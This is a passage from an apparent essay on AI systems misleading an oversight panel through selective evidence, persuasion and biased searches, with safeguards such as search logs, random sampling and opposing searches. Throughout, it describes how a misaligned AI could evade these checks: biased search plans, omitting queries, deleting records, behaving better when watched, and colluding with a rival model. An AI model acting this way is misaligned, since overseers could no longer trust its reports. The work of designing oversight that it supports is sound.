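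Half of the 60 people the test implicates are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict all 60. The judge knows the test's error rates and why the prosecutor chose it, and reasons correctly. But the judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases (30 convictions and 40 acquittals), the same number as by acquitting everyone, so the investigation was of no use to the judge. It gave the prosecutor twice as many convictions as a perfect investigation would have.

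A real prosecutor could not tune a test so precisely, but a less precise test can mislead in the same way. Suppose the panel wants to certify honest models, and an AI system suggests a test that every honest model and many dishonest ones pass. The panel could publish all the results, and anyone who reran the test would get the same ones. The bias would be in the choice of test, and readers would notice it only if they asked how often dishonest models pass.

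### Persuading people with facts

Chatbots are most persuasive when they supply many factual claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about a political issue. The researchers instructed the model to persuade them of a particular position. They then compared people's opinions, on a 100-point scale, with those of people who had no such conversation.

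Presenting facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to people's moral values was less persuasive than that basic instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasion between the conditions. For one of the models, more than a third of the effect remained a month later.

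The researchers rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate, but the settings that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other strategies. In the most persuasive combinations of settings, the models made about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30 percent of those claims were inaccurate.

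Fact-checkers might not be able to stop this by catching the false claims, because those claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it produced more falsehoods but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, conversations with more false claims were not more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A chatbot that told only the truth might therefore have persuaded people about as well, by choosing truths that favoured its side. This is an inference, because the researchers did not test a truth-only chatbot or record what the models left out.

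The amount AI writes may also explain why it persuades better than people do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue (2026)* found that AI systems lost their advantage over skilled human persuaders when limited in how much they could write. The number of checkable claims predicted success for human persuaders too. Limiting the length of the panel's report would therefore make readers harder to sway, as well as making spot checks more effective.

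The panel's members may be at greater risk than the public, because they spend weeks talking with the system that helps them write the report, while the public sees a fixed text. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations with a model were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message the model had written.

### One-sided searches

An AI system can collect one-sided evidence even when nobody intends it. A research tool that finds a supporting document first may search for more like it and stop before it finds the objections. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, measured this by giving tools a fixed collection of documents and changing only the order of the search results. They scored each document from −1 (strongly against a claim) to +1 (strongly for it).

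One test used a public tool called Open Deep Research on 36 debatable claims. After the tool had opened two documents, the documents' average score differed by 0.58 depending on whether supporting or opposing documents came first. In 49 percent of runs, the overall position of the opened documents (for, against or neutral) differed from that of the whole collection. The order also affected later searches, and by the fourth search, 64 percent of the paired runs were using different search terms. The effect was smaller on 200 medical questions, where the order changed the average by 0.24 after four rounds. A real search engine is unlikely to put all the evidence for one side first, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to everyday use.

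Xiao and colleagues also developed a correction that starts by predicting every document's score, including those the tool never opened. Whenever the tool opens a document, the method compares the real score with the prediction and gives the difference more weight if the tool had been unlikely to choose that document. If the document had half the average chance of being chosen, the difference counts double. The correction cut the effect of the order from 0.58 to 0.07, and the share of runs that pointed in the wrong direction from 49 to 31 percent. But most of the gain in accuracy came from the predictions. The predictions alone had an average error of 0.24, compared with 0.23 for the full method and 0.57 when using only the documents the tool had read.

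The correction works only if someone knows which documents are in the whole collection and has recorded the tool's chance of choosing each one. If the tool could never have opened some of them, the method gives a range instead of a single figure. Suppose the tool could not have opened a quarter of the documents, and the rest have an average score of +0.3. The true average could be anywhere from about −0.03 to +0.48, so the full collection might count slightly against the claim.

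A tool can also find the right records but not use them properly. *DRNOISE (2026)* left the accurate records in place and added one plausible document that stated a conflicting answer. Research tools did not consistently go back to the records to check which answer was right. Tools can also report selectively after the research is finished. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite two case studies from 2026 in which AI research agents seem to have selectively reported their results rather than invented them.

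### Fixing the search plan in advance

Before the search begins, the panel could publish a plan that names the databases, search terms, dates and rules for including a document. This prevents the AI system from stopping as soon as the evidence looks favourable, or from changing the rules to exclude an awkward study. It also limits the choice among defensible analyses. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for the same reasons.

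A strict plan would prevent the panel from following unexpected leads, as a good investigator does. The panel could allow extra searches and label their results, so that readers know which evidence came from outside the plan.

A misaligned system that writes the plan could design it to favor a conclusion and then report every result honestly, like Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor. People should therefore write the plan themselves, or at least ask critics of the expected conclusion to add search terms. Even then, the system may know much of the literature from its training, so it could foresee which of two reasonable-sounding plans would miss the damaging studies and recommend that one.

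### Publishing the search log and the rejected evidence

A search log lists every query the system ran, every document it opened, and every document it rejected and why. Readers then know that there were ten tosses, not four. This removes much of the uncertainty Dye described, so readers can treat an unexplained gap as a bad sign.

Farina and colleagues point out that a disclosure rule requiring senders to fill all the available space does little when they have plenty of favourable evidence. They also doubt that anyone could enforce a direct ban on selecting evidence, because selection is so hard to detect.

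The search tool should write the log, since an AI system that kept its own could leave out a query. Publishing everything may be impossible if some documents are private or under copyright. The log will also be long, and a spot check of the rejected documents could easily miss a single decisive one.

A misaligned system could still keep a document out of the log by never searching for it. If it had learned in training that a certain phrase would bring up a damaging study, it could search for a different phrase. The log would be complete and accurate, so to detect the omission, a reader would have to notice that an obvious search was missing.

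### Letting people choose the records

People can also prevent the AI system from choosing the evidence. If a viewer had picked four of the ten tosses at random, the chance that all four were heads would have been 1 in 210. Similarly, the panel could ask the developer for a random sample of the model's past conversations instead of accepting examples that the developer or an AI system picked.

Like a spot check, a random sample can easily miss something rare. Drawing one also requires access to all the records, which a developer may refuse for privacy or secrecy reasons. If people choose records by judgement instead, they need to know where to look, and an AI system that advises them on this regains some of its influence.

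A system that cannot choose the sample could still skew the records. It might delete some before the sample is drawn, if it had access to them, or behave better in conversations it expected someone to keep. To detect deletions, the panel needs a list of the records from a source the system does not control, such as a server that numbers each conversation as it happens. Gaps in the numbering would then show that records were missing.

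### Looking for a pattern across many reports

Omissions that can't be detected in a single report may become apparent across a hundred reports. *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation? (2022)* proposes training AI detectors to recognise manipulative techniques, but acknowledges that they would miss some manipulation, such as a chatbot undermining a group by avoiding positive statements about it. It suggests measuring the average tone of the chatbot's statements about different groups instead.

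The panel could adapt this by having its AI system write reports on many companies whose failings people have already documented. If the system left out 10 percent of the known failings of most companies but 40 percent of its own developer's, the panel would have good reason to distrust it. People would have to do a lot of work to establish what each report should have included, and the test would miss a system that was generally fair but hid one important fact.

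Software can catch some omissions in a single report. Forethought has sketched a reading tool that would flag selective quotation by comparing a sentence with the work it cites. Forethought estimates that annotating an hour's reading would cost at least a dollar, and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars, which could be worthwhile for a report with many readers. The tool could catch a misleading quotation because the missing words are in the cited document. It would have to run its own search to find a contrary study that the report never mentions.

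### Commissioning an opposing search

The panel could ask a second AI system to find the best evidence that the report is wrong. In the coin example, an opponent with access to all ten tosses would show the six tails, and viewers would then know all ten results without having to trust either side. Debate also sets AI systems against each other, but usually to find flaws in an argument rather than missing documents.

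The challenger needs equally good access to the evidence. In the model by Ben-Porath and colleagues, adding a challenger leads to the best choice of project only if both sides are equally likely to have evidence. If one side has better access, its influence still distorts the decision. An opposing search limited to the public web will not balance one that can read a company's files.

The first system should also be able to reply. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) models a trial in which each side searches for evidence and chooses what to present. In the model, letting one side attack the other's evidence does not reduce errors if the other cannot reply. The attacks make honest witnesses look dishonest too, so mistakes in favour of one side are replaced by mistakes in favour of the other. The parties also put less effort into gathering evidence that the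 opponent could discredit, which makes decisions worse overall. With a right of reply, the court makes fewer errors from the same evidence, but the parties still put less effort into gathering it.

Adding more opponents can leave the audience worse off when disclosure is costly. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that each party may then disclose less because it expects the others to disclose.

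Adding an opposing search takes about twice the work and can make a settled question look open. If 95 of 100 studies support a claim and each side presents its five best, readers see five studies on each side. Each side should therefore report how many studies it found, with a log to back up the number.

As with debate, a misaligned system could defeat this remedy by colluding with its opponent, and two honest systems might share a blind spot. The panel should therefore choose an opponent from a rival developer. The panel can also reward anyone, human or AI, who finds important evidence that the report left out. Finding a missing document may take weeks, but confirming that it exists and that the report doesn't mention it takes only minutes. People would still have to judge whether it changes the conclusion.
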